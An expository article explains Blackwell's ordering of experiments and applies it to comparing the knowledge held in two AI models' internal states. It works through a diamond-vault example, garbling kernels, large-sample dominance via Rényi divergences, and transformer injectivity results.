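# Comparing what two AI models know using Blackwell informativeness of their internal states

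## What it means to compare two models' knowledge

Blackwell informativeness ranks sources of information by how useful they are for making decisions. The statistician David Blackwell set it out in papers published in 1951 and 1953. One source ranks at least as high as another if anyone would do at least as well using it, whatever their decision and prior beliefs. The ranking is partial because, for many pairs of sources, each is more useful than the other for some decisions. A few writers have since proposed applying the idea to AI models by treating the numbers a neural network computes internally as a source of information about the world.

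Suppose an overseer, a person or institution that uses a model to help make decisions, has two models, such as an old one and its intended replacement. The overseer wants to know whether the new model has all the relevant knowledge that the old one has. If so, the overseer can retire the old model without making any decision worse; otherwise, the old model is worth keeping for at least one decision. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, lists comparing internal representations across model families among the unresolved problems of language model research, and suggests Blackwell's ordering as an alternative to the current practice of comparing benchmark scores.

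### Why benchmark scores do not answer the question

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. People usually want to learn something broader from it, such as how well a model reasons about mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a term from social science to AI and calls such a capability a construct. Researchers can't measure a construct directly, as they can a person's height, so they infer it from indicators.

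A model's benchmark score is often weak evidence of how it would do on questions outside the benchmark. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They point out that the items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set its designers could have used. In 27% of the benchmarks, the designers chose items at least partly because the data were readily available. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic easy because calculators are banned. A model's score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

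Better sampling would help, but an average score still wouldn't show which questions each model got right. Two models that both score 80% may have answered the same questions correctly, or they may both be right on as few as 60% of the questions, with each also right on another 20% that the other gets wrong. In the second case, each model knows something the other doesn't.

Another problem is that a benchmark normally scores what a model says. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion followed in half the problems, but the model always answered YES, so it scored exactly 50%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the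 numbers inside the network. The classifier scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one about 96% of the time, on logical structures absent from its own training data.

In the same experiments, the scores for free-form replies made the smaller of two sibling models look better at logic. The model with 4 billion parameters scored 93.2% and the one with 8 billion scored 84.8%, but classifiers trained on their internals did equally well. Much of the larger model's deficit came from 113 replies that contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers restricted both models to those two words, the larger one scored slightly higher.

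Villuri and colleagues used synthetic tasks and small models. Most of the missing information was already present in the probabilities the models gave to YES and NO, so an overseer with access to those probabilities would not have needed to look much deeper. Crude scoring therefore explains much of the missing information, but it may not explain all of it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions, such as who manufactured a given vehicle. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. A method that read the models' internals scored 40% higher on average than the best method that used only output probabilities. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had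 failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The gap between what a model knows internally and what its outputs show varies between models. Gekhman and colleagues found a gap of 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. Output scores can therefore rank models in the wrong order. A comparison of what two models know has to start from their internals, and it needs a definition of "knows" that applies to both.

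### States, signals and internal states

Blackwell's framework begins with a *state of the world*, the fact that a decision depends on and that the decision maker cannot observe directly. For example, if a vault is supposed to contain a diamond, the state is whether the diamond is still there. The overseer does not know, because they have only camera footage that a thief could have tampered with. This example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on how to train a model to tell its overseer what it knows about facts the overseer cannot check.

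Before consulting any model, the overseer has a *prior*, a probability for each state, here 1/2 for "present" and 1/2 for "gone". The overseer then receives a signal and updates the prior to a *posterior*.

How much a signal should change beliefs about the state depends on how likely the signal was in each state. Blackwell called a table of these probabilities an *experiment*. The table has one row for each state and one column for each signal, and each entry is the probability of that signal in that state, so every row adds up to 1. In an example from Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the state is whether a drug is good or bad, and the signal is whether a patient recovers. The patient recovers with probability 3/4 if the drug is good and 1/4 if it is bad.

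To treat an AI model as an experiment, we have to say what its signals are. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, and for each position in the input (roughly, each word or patch of an image), it computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. The list at a given layer and position is an *internal state*, and it serves as the signal. The network computes this internal state from the footage, so it is different from the state of the world, which is the diamond's location.

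The probabilities in the table come from the variety of inputs, since a network computes the same activations every time it receives the same input. Many recordings are compatible with the diamond being in its place, and they differ in light, camera angle and who walks past. An entry of 0.9 means that 90% of the inputs the overseer might encounter with the diamond present lead to that kind of internal state. Changing the mix of inputs, for example by adding more night-time footage, may change the entry.

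Two networks' knowledge can be compared even though their internal states consist of thousands of numbers that do not correspond from one network to the other. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, explains that two experiments lead to identical decisions if they produce the same posteriors with the same probabilities, even if their raw signals differ. So one can group a network's internal states by the posterior each supports and ignore everything else about them. Networks of different sizes and designs then become comparable, because each state is reduced to probabilities about the same diamond.

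### Three models and a diamond

The overseer now has three models to choose from, with probabilities invented to keep the arithmetic short. Each model's internal states are sorted into two groups, labelled "present" and "gone". Whether the diamond is there or gone, Model A's signal is right with probability 0.9 and Model B's with probability 0.74. Model C's signal is always "present" when the diamond is there, but when the diamond is gone, the signal is "present" or "gone" with probability 1/2 each.

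| State of the world | A: "present" | A: "gone" | B: "present" | B: "gone" | C: "present" | C: "gone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond gone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Bayes' rule turns these tables into posteriors. For each state, multiply the prior by the probability of the signal in that state, then divide by the sum of those products over all states. If A's signal is "present", the posterior probability that the diamond is there is

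(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If A's signal is "gone", the same calculation gives 0.1. For B the two posteriors are 0.74 and 0.26. For C, the signal "present" gives

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3,

and "gone" gives 0, since C's internal state never falls into that group while the diamond is in the vault. C's "present" is thus weaker evidence than either A's or B's, while its "gone" is proof.

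Posteriors always average to the prior, so they can be checked against it. C's signal is "present" three quarters of the time, and 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, which is the prior.

To value an experiment, the overseer needs a *decision problem*, which consists of a prior, a set of available actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. The simplest one here is to guess the state, with a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The *value* of an experiment in a decision problem is the average payoff to someone who picks the best action after each signal. The best guess follows the signal in all three experiments, which gives values of 0.9 for A and 0.74 for B. With C, the guess is right two thirds of the time after "present" and always after "gone", so the value is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.75.

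| Model | Chance of "present" signal | Posterior for diamond present, after "present" | Posterior for diamond present, after "gone" | Value when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1/2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| C | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.75 |

Liang instead measures value as the gain over what the decision maker could get without any signal. A blind guess is right half the time, so the values become 0.4, 0.24 and 0.25, and their order stays the same.

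A *decoder* is any rule that reads an internal state and outputs an action or a prediction. When the internal states fall into two clear groups, this rule can be very simple. With thousands of raw activations, researchers usually have to find the rule by training a *probe*. A probe is a small classifier, typically a linear one, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. The classifier in the logic experiment was a probe. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) stress in *What do your logits know?* that a successful probe shows that information is available in the internal state, but not that the model uses it. Availability may be enough for an overseer who intends to read the internal state, but it is a weaker notion of knowledge than the everyday one.

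### Three choices behind every comparison

The claim that model A knows more than model B is incomplete until we specify which states of the world are at issue, which decoders may read the models' internal states, and which decision problems count.

A single internal state can carry information about many facts at once. Fedzechkina and colleagues showed pictures of simple objects to three models that handle both images and text, and asked a one-word question about one object in each. Probes on the internal states recovered the object's colour, size and material almost perfectly, including details the question had left out, along with the number of objects in the background. The object's position was harder to recover. Each of these facts has its own table of probabilities, and two models may rank differently from one fact to another. A single model can also be uneven. When Villuri and colleagues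 had the 0.6-billion-parameter model from the logic experiment follow an ant through four to six moves on a grid and judge a claim about where it ended up, the best probe ranked true claims above false ones only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. An overseer of the vault might care about the diamond alone, or about the diamond, the guard and the cameras together. In the second case, each combination is a separate state of the world, and there are many more ways for one model to be less informative than the other.

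The choice of decoder can matter just as much. Villuri and colleagues say that a model knows something at a given layer to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from the activations there. By that standard, the small model knew very little about the logic problems in its first few layers, where the probe scored at most 60%, and a great deal by layer 16, where it scored about 95%. But the text of each problem already determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so a decoder of unlimited skill could work out the answer from the text alone. The middle layers put the answer in a form that a simple decoder can pick up. Gekhman and colleagues likewise define a model's knowledge only relative to a method of scoring answers. Two models may well rank differently under linear probes than under more powerful decoders.

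That leaves the decision problems. In the vault example, changing the prior is enough to overturn the ranking. If the three tables and the guessing game stay the same but thefts are rare, with a prior of 1 in 100 for "gone", someone who ignores the models and always guesses "present" is right 99% of the time. A's "gone" signal raises the probability of a theft only to 1 in 12, so the best guess is still "present", and A adds nothing. B is less reliable, so it adds nothing either. C's "gone" signal still proves a theft, and C gives it in half of all thefts, so the value of C is 0.995. C was a distant second at even odds, but it is now the only model that improves the guess.

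A comparison based on a single decision problem can also miss information. In one of Liang's exercises, the decision maker must guess between two equally likely states using a signal that is right three quarters of the time. They may also look at a second, independent signal of the same quality. When the two signals agree, the posterior for the state they indicate rises from 3/4 to 9/10. But the second signal never gives the decision maker a reason to change the guess, so the value stays at 0.75. That signal might be very valuable to someone who could also decline to guess and would lose heavily by guessing wrong.

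Blackwell compared experiments across every decision problem, and his theorem gives an exact condition for one experiment to be at least as good as another in all of them. This is the most demanding standard available, and the natural one for an overseer who cannot foresee what the model will be needed for. An overseer who cares about only a few kinds of decision can compare the models on those alone, and will more often find that one model is the better choice.

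## Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's condition is that the less informative signal could be a noisy copy of the more informative one. In the vault example, Model B stands in this relation to Model A. Suppose someone reads A's signal and, with probability 0.2, swaps it for the opposite one. If the diamond is present, the result is "present" with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

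which is exactly B's entry. By symmetry, the result is also right with probability 0.74 when the diamond is gone. So anyone who has A can produce a signal with B's table, and they can do it without knowing where the diamond is.

A rule like this swap is a *kernel*. It gives the probability of each signal of the second experiment for each signal of the first, and these probabilities don't depend on the state of the world. With finite tables, a kernel is a table K with no negative entries and rows that sum to 1. If the first experiment is P, the second is the matrix product Q = PK, and Q is called a *garbling* of P. In the swap, K has 0.8 on its diagonal and 0.2 in the other two cells. Garbling need not be random. In one of Liang's examples, someone observes two independent signals and forgets the second.

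### The theorem

For two experiments P and Q about the same finite set of states, the following conditions are equivalent, and P *dominates* Q if they hold.

1. Q is a garbling of P.
2. For any set of actions, every decision rule that is feasible with Q is also feasible with P. A rule here means a probability for each action in each state.
3. P is at least as valuable as Q in every decision problem.
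4. P's posteriors are at least as spread out as Q's: the average of any convex function of the posterior is at least as high under P.

*Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2023) traces the equivalence of value and garbling to Blackwell's 1953 paper, where he credited part of it to Sherman and Stein. The definition of "more informative" is older, and Blackwell's 1951 paper attributed it to unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

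The fourth condition involves convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards. Spreading out a convex function's inputs without moving their average never lowers its average value. At even prior odds, B's two posteriors for "present" are 0.74 and 0.26, and A's are 0.9 and 0.1. Each of B's posteriors is a weighted average of A's, for instance 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A's posteriors are B's spread out around the same average, which economists call a mean-preserving spread.

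Convex functions matter because the value of a belief is a convex function of that belief. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) starts from the expected payoff of a single action, which is a straight line when plotted against the probability of a state. A decision maker picks the action with the highest line at their current belief, so the value of a belief follows the upper edge of these lines, which never bends downwards. More spread-out posteriors are therefore worth at least as much in every decision problem.

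### Why a garbling is never worth more

One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Let Q = PK, and let d be any decision rule for someone who has Q, where d(a | y) is the probability of taking action a after signal y. Someone who has P can look at their own signal x, draw an imitation signal y with probability K(x, y), and then follow d. In state s, they take action a with probability

Σₓ P(s, x) Σᵧ K(x, y) d(a | y) = Σᵧ [Σₓ P(s, x) K(x, y)] d(a | y) = Σᵧ Q(s, y) d(a | y).

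The last expression is the probability of action a for someone who has Q and follows d. The two people take the same actions with the same probabilities in every state, so they have the same average payoff for any prior and any payoffs. If d is the best rule available with Q, the imitation does as well as that rule, and the best rule with P does at least as well as the imitation, so P is at least as valuable as Q.

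In practice, nobody who had P would add the noise. The imitation only shows that P is at least as useful as the experiment it imitates. The decision maker can carry it out without knowing the state, because K doesn't depend on the state.

The prior plays no role in the proof, and one prior is enough to test dominance if it gives every state some probability. An average payoff multiplies each payoff by the probability of its state, so changing the prior has the same effect on the ranking of experiments as rescaling the payoffs in each state. Comparing two experiments across all payoffs at even odds therefore also covers the cases where thefts are rare.

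### Searching for the kernel

P dominates Q exactly when there is a matrix K with no negative entries and rows that each sum to 1 such that PK = Q. These conditions are all linear in the entries of K, so checking whether such a K exists is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely.

The vault tables are small enough to solve by hand. Each has two states and two signals, and inverting the first matrix leaves only one candidate for K. To get C from A, the candidate is

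| | C: "present" | C: "gone" |
|---|---|---|
| A: "present" | 1.0625 | -0.0625 |
| A: "gone" | 0.4375 | 0.5625 |

The rows sum to 1, but a probability cannot be negative, so C is not a garbling of A. C never gives a false "gone", while both of A's signals sometimes occur when the diamond is in the vault. Any rule that turns either of A's signals into "gone" will therefore sometimes give a false "gone", and only a negative probability could cancel those errors.

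In the other direction, the candidate for getting A from C is

| | A: "present" | A: "gone" |
|---|---|---|
| C: "present" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C: "gone" | -0.7 | 1.7 |

This fails too, so A and C are incomparable. B and C are also incomparable. B cannot dominate C, because A dominates B and would then dominate C too. Nor can C dominate B, because getting B from C would require a garbling matrix with a negative entry (-0.22).

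When P has more signals than states, many tables K may satisfy PK = Q, and we have to look for one without negative entries. QuantEcon's lecture does this numerically by finding the kernel K that brings PK as close to Q as possible. In its example, a three-signal experiment reproduces a two-signal one with an error of about 0.000000005, which is zero up to rounding. The smallest error in the other direction is 0.14. Measures of approximate dominance also start from this kind of remaining error.

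*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives a geometric shortcut for checking whether P dominates Q when P has as many signals as there are states. One state serves as a reference, and each signal's probability in every other state is divided by its probability in the reference state. These likelihood ratios are the coordinates of a point representing the signal. With three states, P's three points form a triangle unless they fall on one line. P dominates Q exactly when all of Q's points lie inside the triangle or on its edge. The weights that express a point as an average of the corners are its barycentric coordinates, and at least one is negative when the point lies outside the triangle.

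With two states, the triangle becomes an interval. If "gone" is the reference state, A's two signals have likelihood ratios of 9 and 1/9. B's ratios are about 2.85 and 0.35, both inside A's interval, so A dominates B. C's ratios are 2 and 0, and A does not dominate C because 0 is outside A's interval. C's interval, from 0 to 2, contains neither A's 9 nor B's 2.85, so C dominates neither of them. These results match the matrix calculations, and Liu's formula for the kernel gives the same -0.0625.

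Failures like these are common. Renou and Venel cite an example from the statistician Erich Lehmann in which two instruments measure an unknown quantity. The first has an error spread evenly between -1/3 and 1/3, and the second has an error spread evenly between -1/2 and 1/2. The first is more precise, yet neither dominates the other.

### A decision in which C beats A

Since A does not dominate C, the theorem guarantees a decision problem in which C is worth more. For example, suppose the prior probability of a theft is 1/2, and an overseer must decide whether to raise an alarm. Raising it has a payoff of 1 if the diamond is gone and -19 if it is still there, while staying quiet has a payoff of 0. The alarm therefore has a positive expected payoff only if the probability of a theft is above 19/20. After A's "gone" signal, that probability is 0.9, so the alarm's expected payoff is 0.9 - 19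 × 0.1 = -1. An overseer with A never raises the alarm, and A is worth 0. C's "gone" signal proves a theft and occurs a quarter of the time, so C is worth 0.25.

The ranking depends on the cost of a false alarm, c. Raising the alarm on "gone" is worth (0.9 - 0.1c)/2 with A and 0.25 with C, regardless of c. The two models are equally good at c = 4. C is better when c is above 4, and A is better when c is between 1/9 and 4. Below 1/9, the overseer would ignore both models and always raise the alarm. High false-alarm costs therefore favour C, which is occasionally certain, over A, which is usually right, just as rare thefts do in the guessing game.

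The same alarm shows what A's dominance over B does and does not permit. An overseer who can have only one of the two should choose A. But B may still be useful alongside A. Suppose the two models make their mistakes independently. Both signals are "gone" with probability 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666 after a theft and 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026 otherwise. Raising the alarm only when they agree on "gone" is worth

(0.666 - 19 × 0.026)/2 = 0.086,

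while A alone is worth nothing. If B's signal really were A's with random swaps, B would add nothing. Both cases have the same two tables. As Liang points out, a garbling relation between two tables does not settle how the signals occur together. Börgers keeps a separate term for the stronger relation: P makes Q *redundant* if having both is never better than having P alone.

### From a failed search to a decision problem

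The harder half of the theorem is that whenever no kernel turns P into Q, Q is worth more than P in some decision problem. With only two actions, a picture shows why. Each alarm rule gives a point (x, y), where x is the probability of an alarm when the diamond is present and y is the probability of an alarm when it is gone. With A, raising the alarm on "gone" gives (0.1, 0.9), raising it on "present" gives (0.9, 0.1), never raising it gives (0, 0), and always raising it gives (1, 1). By choosing at random among these four rules, the overseer can reach exactly the points in the parallelogram with these corners.

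With B, raising the alarm on "gone" gives the point (0.26, 0.74), which is inside the parallelogram. With C, the same rule gives (0, 0.5), which is outside because y can never exceed 9x with A. The line y = 19x therefore separates C's point from every point A can reach. Its slope corresponds to a payoff rule that adds 1 for each correct alarm and subtracts 19 for each false one.

The general proof does the same in more dimensions. Liang's version, which follows one by Henrique de Oliveira, rests on the separating hyperplane theorem, by which a flat surface can separate a closed, bounded convex set from any point outside it. The tables of the form PK are such a set, since a random choice between two kernels is itself a kernel. If Q is not among them, there is a number v(s, y) for each state s and signal y such that

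Σ v(s, y) Q(s, y) > Σ v(s, y) (PK)(s, y) for every kernel K.

Now let each of Q's signals name an action, let v be the payoffs, and let all states be equally likely. Someone with Q can take the action that the signal names, for an expected payoff equal to the left-hand side divided by the number of states. Any rule that someone with P uses to turn signals into actions is a kernel K, so their expected payoff is strictly lower. This contradicts the assumption that P is at least as valuable as Q in every decision problem.

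It is surprising that if P is always at least as valuable as Q, the same kernel works for every decision. Börgers shows why by proving the theorem with a game. One player chooses a decision rule for someone with Q, trying to maximize the loss from using P instead. The other chooses a kernel to minimize that loss. In equilibrium, the second player has one kernel that works against every choice the first could make, and Börgers shows that this kernel must turn P into Q exactly.

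### Mutual information and the "less noisy" order

A more familiar way to compare signals is *mutual information*, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the state, measured in bits. At even odds, the overseer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the diamond. A's signal leaves 0.47 bits on average and C's leaves 0.69, so A carries about 0.53 bits and C about 0.31. A scores much higher than C even though its signal is worthless for the alarm.

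If one experiment dominates another, it provides at least as much mutual information. QuantEcon's lecture explains why, using a criterion from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who counted any concave function of beliefs (one that never bends upwards) as a measure of uncertainty. One experiment dominates another if and only if it leaves no more uncertainty on average than the other under every such measure. Mutual information uses only one of these measures, Shannon entropy, so an overseer who ranks models by bits has in effect chosen one kind of decision to care about.

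Information theorists use a stronger order that is still weaker than dominance. P is *less noisy* than Q if P's signal carries at least as much mutual information as Q's about every variable that is related to the signals only through the state. For example, thefts might be more common when a particular guard is on duty. If the guard affects the models' signals in no other way, the less noisy model's signal must carry at least as many bits as the other's about who was on duty. If P dominates Q, then P is also less noisy than Q, because adding noise to a signal cannot increase its mutual information with anything.

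The reverse implication fails, as a fourth model shows. Model D's signal identifies the state with certainty 70% of the time and is blank the other 30%, whether or not the diamond is there. D is less noisy than A. The standard test is whether D's lead in mutual information is a concave function of the prior, which holds for these two models because 0.7 is at least (0.9 - 0.1)² = 0.64. At even odds, D also carries 0.7 bits to A's 0.53. Yet at the same odds, someone who has to guess whether the diamond is there is right 85% of the time with D, counting a coin flip after each blank, and 90% of the time with A. So a model can carry more bits at every prior, about the diamond and anything that influences it, and still be worse for an ordinary decision.

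### Many observations of the same state

An overseer may observe the vault more than once. Blackwell showed in 1951 that if P dominates Q, then n independent observations from P dominate n from Q. He also asked whether repetition could make incomparable experiments comparable, and Stein and Torgersen gave early examples in which it does. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) gives an almost complete answer for two states. In that paper, P dominates Q *in large samples* if n observations from P dominate n from Q for every sufficiently large n.

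Their answer uses *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how different an experiment's signals are in the two states. For a number t other than 1, the divergence of state 1 from state 0 is

1/(t - 1) × log Σₓ P₁(x)ᵗ P₀(x)¹⁻ᵗ,

where P₁ and P₀ are the two rows of the table. Raising t puts more weight on signals that are strong evidence for state 1. The limit as t approaches 1 is the well-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, and as t grows without bound only the strongest possible evidence counts. Mu and colleagues proved that P dominates Q in large samples exactly when all of P's divergences are higher, for every positive t and in both directions. The theorem excludes pairs whose strongest evidence for either state is equally strong, and it requires that no signal of Q rule out a state.

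This condition is necessary because each divergence corresponds to the value of an experiment in a particular decision problem, and a dominant experiment must be at least as valuable in all of them. Repetition cannot change which experiment has the higher divergence, since n independent observations multiply every divergence by n. Sufficiency is harder to prove, and Mu and colleagues did so by estimating how quickly the probability of unusually weak or strong evidence shrinks as observations accumulate.

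Model D illustrates the effect. It does not dominate A on a single recording, but it does on two or more independent recordings. Two recordings from D are both blank only 9% of the time, so a guess based on them is wrong 4.5% of the time, while a guess based on two recordings from A is wrong 10% of the time. This is enough for dominance because a signal that is always either proof or blank dominates another if it does at least as well at the even-odds guess.

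One of Mu and colleagues' examples amounts to a weaker version of D that is blank half the time. A single signal from it carries 0.5 bits, less than A's 0.53, yet it also dominates A in large samples. In smaller samples, adding one recording can change whether it dominates. With six recordings, the weaker D is wrong 0.78% of the time and A 0.86%, so the weaker D dominates. With seven, the error rates are 0.39% and 0.27%, so it does not. It dominates again at eight, does not at nine, and then dominates at every number from ten on.

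A and C are incomparable at every sample size. C sometimes proves a theft, which A never does, however many recordings it reads. But n "present" signals favour "present" by 9ⁿ to 1 with A and by at most 2ⁿ to 1 with C, so at every n some decisions require more confidence than C can supply.

For models that do become comparable, Mu and colleagues also measure how much more informative one is than the other. Their *dominance ratio* is the smallest ratio between the two experiments' divergences. In large samples, one observation from P is worth at least that many from Q. For A and B, the dominance ratio is about 2.1. The largest ratio, about 3.9, is the corresponding upper limit. An overseer with plenty of footage could therefore treat one recording read by A as worth between about 2.1 and 3.9 recordings read by B.

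Large-sample dominance is useful even when there is only one recording. Mu and colleagues show that, ties aside, all of P's divergences are higher than Q's exactly when there is an independent source R such that P and R together dominate Q and R together. Two models that look incomparable on their own may therefore be comparable for an overseer who also has an independent source, such as a good guard.

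All these results assume that the observations are independent given the state of the world. Running a model twice on the same footage does not give independent observations, because the internal state is the same both times. Recordings from several cameras might be independent, but a thief who fools one camera with a photograph of the diamond can probably fool the others, and then ten recordings may be little more informative than one.

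The theory is less complete for facts with more than two possible values, which include many that an overseer cares about. Mu and colleagues derived similar necessary conditions for any number of states and conjectured that they were sufficient. Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023) proved a slightly different version in *Matrix Majorization in Large Samples*. In their version, P dominates Q in large samples if every divergence in a family that compares all the states at once, along with certain limiting cases, is strictly higher for P. Mu and colleagues had allowed ties in some of the limiting cases. Farooq and colleagues did not know whether any pair of experiments met the conjectured conditions but not the proven ones.

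Liu found one in September 2026, with three states and two signals.

| State | P: first signal | P: second signal | Q: first signal | Q: second signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

Q looks like the weaker experiment, since its probabilities are never further from 1/2 than P's. Liu proved that the pair meets all of Mu and colleagues' conditions, yet P does not dominate Q at any sample size. For a single observation, this is because Q is not a garbling of P. P's rows for states 1 and 2 average to its row for state 0, and any garbling of P has the same property. Q's rows for states 1 and 2 average to 17/30 and 13/30, which differs from its row for state 0. Q can therefore help distinguish state 0 from an even mixture of the other two states, which P cannot do. If all three states are equally likely, and the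 payoff is 2 for correctly naming state 0 and 1 for correctly ruling it out, the best expected payoff is 2/3 with P and 32/45, or about 0.71, with Q.

For larger samples, Liu again uses likelihood ratios, with state 0 as the reference. After n observations, each possible sequence of P's signals has one ratio for state 1 and one for state 2. Their product is always 0.64ⁿ, so if each sequence is plotted as a point, all the points lie on one hyperbola. If Q's observations were a garbling of P's, each of Q's points would be an average of P's points. An average of two or more different points on the hyperbola lies strictly above it, but Q's point for the sequence in which the second signal comes up every time lies exactly on it. That point would therefore have to coincide with one of P's. Its ratio for state 1 is 6ⁿ/5ⁿ, while P's ratios for state 1 are all a power of 2 divided by 5ⁿ. Since 6ⁿ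 is never a power of 2, no kernel can turn P's observations into Q's. Liu checked the argument in the proof-checking language Lean.

The pair is consistent with Farooq and colleagues' theorem because it fails their stricter test. One of the test's limiting cases amounts to taking each signal's probability in state 0, dividing it by the square root of the product of its probabilities in the other two states, and comparing the largest results for P and Q. The two are equal, at 0.5/√(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.25 for P and 0.5/√(0.6 × 4/15) = 1.25 for Q.

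*Matrix Majorization in Large Samples with Varying Support Restrictions* (2024) gives versions of the conditions for experiments in which some signals are impossible in some states, as "gone" is for C when the diamond is present. *Multivariate Majorization of Continuous Statistical Experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extends the many-state conditions to continuous signals, which are closer to a neural network's activations than two groups are. With three or more states, P dominates Q in large samples if all the inequalities are strict. If there is a tie, P may fail to dominate Q however many observations the overseer collects.

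## Why language models that lose no information come out equal

Suppose two language models receive the same prompt, and an overseer may use any decoder on their internal states. Blackwell's order will then almost always rank the models as equal, even if one of them is untrained, because a language model's internal state normally identifies the exact prompt that produced it. Anyone who has one model's internal state can recover the prompt and use it to compute the other model's internal state.

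### From one-to-one internal states to a tie

Let E be the experiment whose signal is the prompt itself, so that E(s, x) is the probability of prompt x in state s. A network with fixed weights turns each prompt x into a single internal state h(x). This map is a kernel because h(x) depends on the state of the world only through the prompt. The network's experiment P is therefore a garbling of E, so reading the prompt is at least as valuable as reading any network's internal state.

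Now suppose that h is one-to-one, or *injective*, meaning that no two prompts lead to the same internal state. Then some rule recovers x from h(x). That rule is a kernel too, so E is also a garbling of P, and the two experiments are equally valuable in every decision problem.

The same holds for a second injective network, with internal states g(x) and experiment Q. We can get Q from P by recovering x from h(x) and running the second network on it, and get P from Q by recovering x from g(x) and running the first. Each network therefore dominates the other, whatever states of the world the overseer cares about.

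For example, suppose the vault's overseer has no footage and relies on a guard, who files one of three reports each night. The overseer feeds the report to a trained network and to an untrained one, whose weights still have their random starting values. Each internal state is two numbers.

| Guard's report | Probability if diamond present | Probability if diamond gone | Trained network | Untrained network |
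|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing to report" | 0.7 | 0.3 | (2.0, -1.0) | (0.31, 0.12) |
| "Camera flickered" | 0.2 | 0.6 | (-1.5, 0.4) | (0.30, 0.15) |
| "Alarm tested" | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.2, 3.0) | (0.28, 0.11) |

The two networks have the same table of probabilities with different labels on the signals. At even odds, the best guess is right with probability (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.7 using either network, or using the report alone. The untrained network's internal states lie close together, but the decoder only has to tell them apart.

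Mutual information and Rényi divergences depend only on the table, so they can't distinguish the networks either. The networks also remain equal for any number of observations. If models A, B and C are all given the same footage and keep every detail of it, their tables differ only because we sorted their internal states into two groups.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made a similar argument about mutual information in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and assumed that it never gives two different sentences the same internal state. It follows that BERT's internal states for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. They considered the assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors of real numbers than sentences. That leaves room for every sentence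 to have its own vector, but a network might still map two sentences to the same one.

### Do language models keep the whole prompt?

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right, almost never produce the same internal state at the last position of two different prompts. This holds even though transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain steps that discard information when taken one at a time. For instance, normalization removes differences in overall scale, and attention blends information from many positions into one. The proof has three steps.

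1. **The internal state is a real-analytic function of the weights.** Real-analytic functions, such as polynomials and exponentials, equal a convergent power series near every point. A transformer combines such functions in ways that preserve this property. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve in the plane has no area.
2. **A network with random starting weights is injective with probability one.** Take two prompts and consider the squared distance between their internal states as a function of the weights. To show that it isn't zero everywhere, we need only one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If their last tokens (words or pieces of words) differ, the network can simply pass the last token through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first difference to the last position. So the weights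 that merge the two prompts have no volume, and a random draw has no chance of hitting them. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the chance that any pair merges is also zero.
3. **Training preserves this.** Gradient descent could only cause trouble by squeezing a region of possible weights into a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues show that each step is locally reversible at almost every point, provided its size is between 0 and 1, so this cannot happen in any fixed number of steps.

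Someone could still build a network that gives different prompts the same internal state, for example by assigning two tokens the same starting vector. The theorems show only that random initialization followed by ordinary training has zero probability of producing such a network.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis to the individual layers and sets out its limits. The theorems treat weights as real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. Common training practices such as clipping large gradients also fall outside the assumptions. For an actual model, then, injectivity is partly an empirical question.

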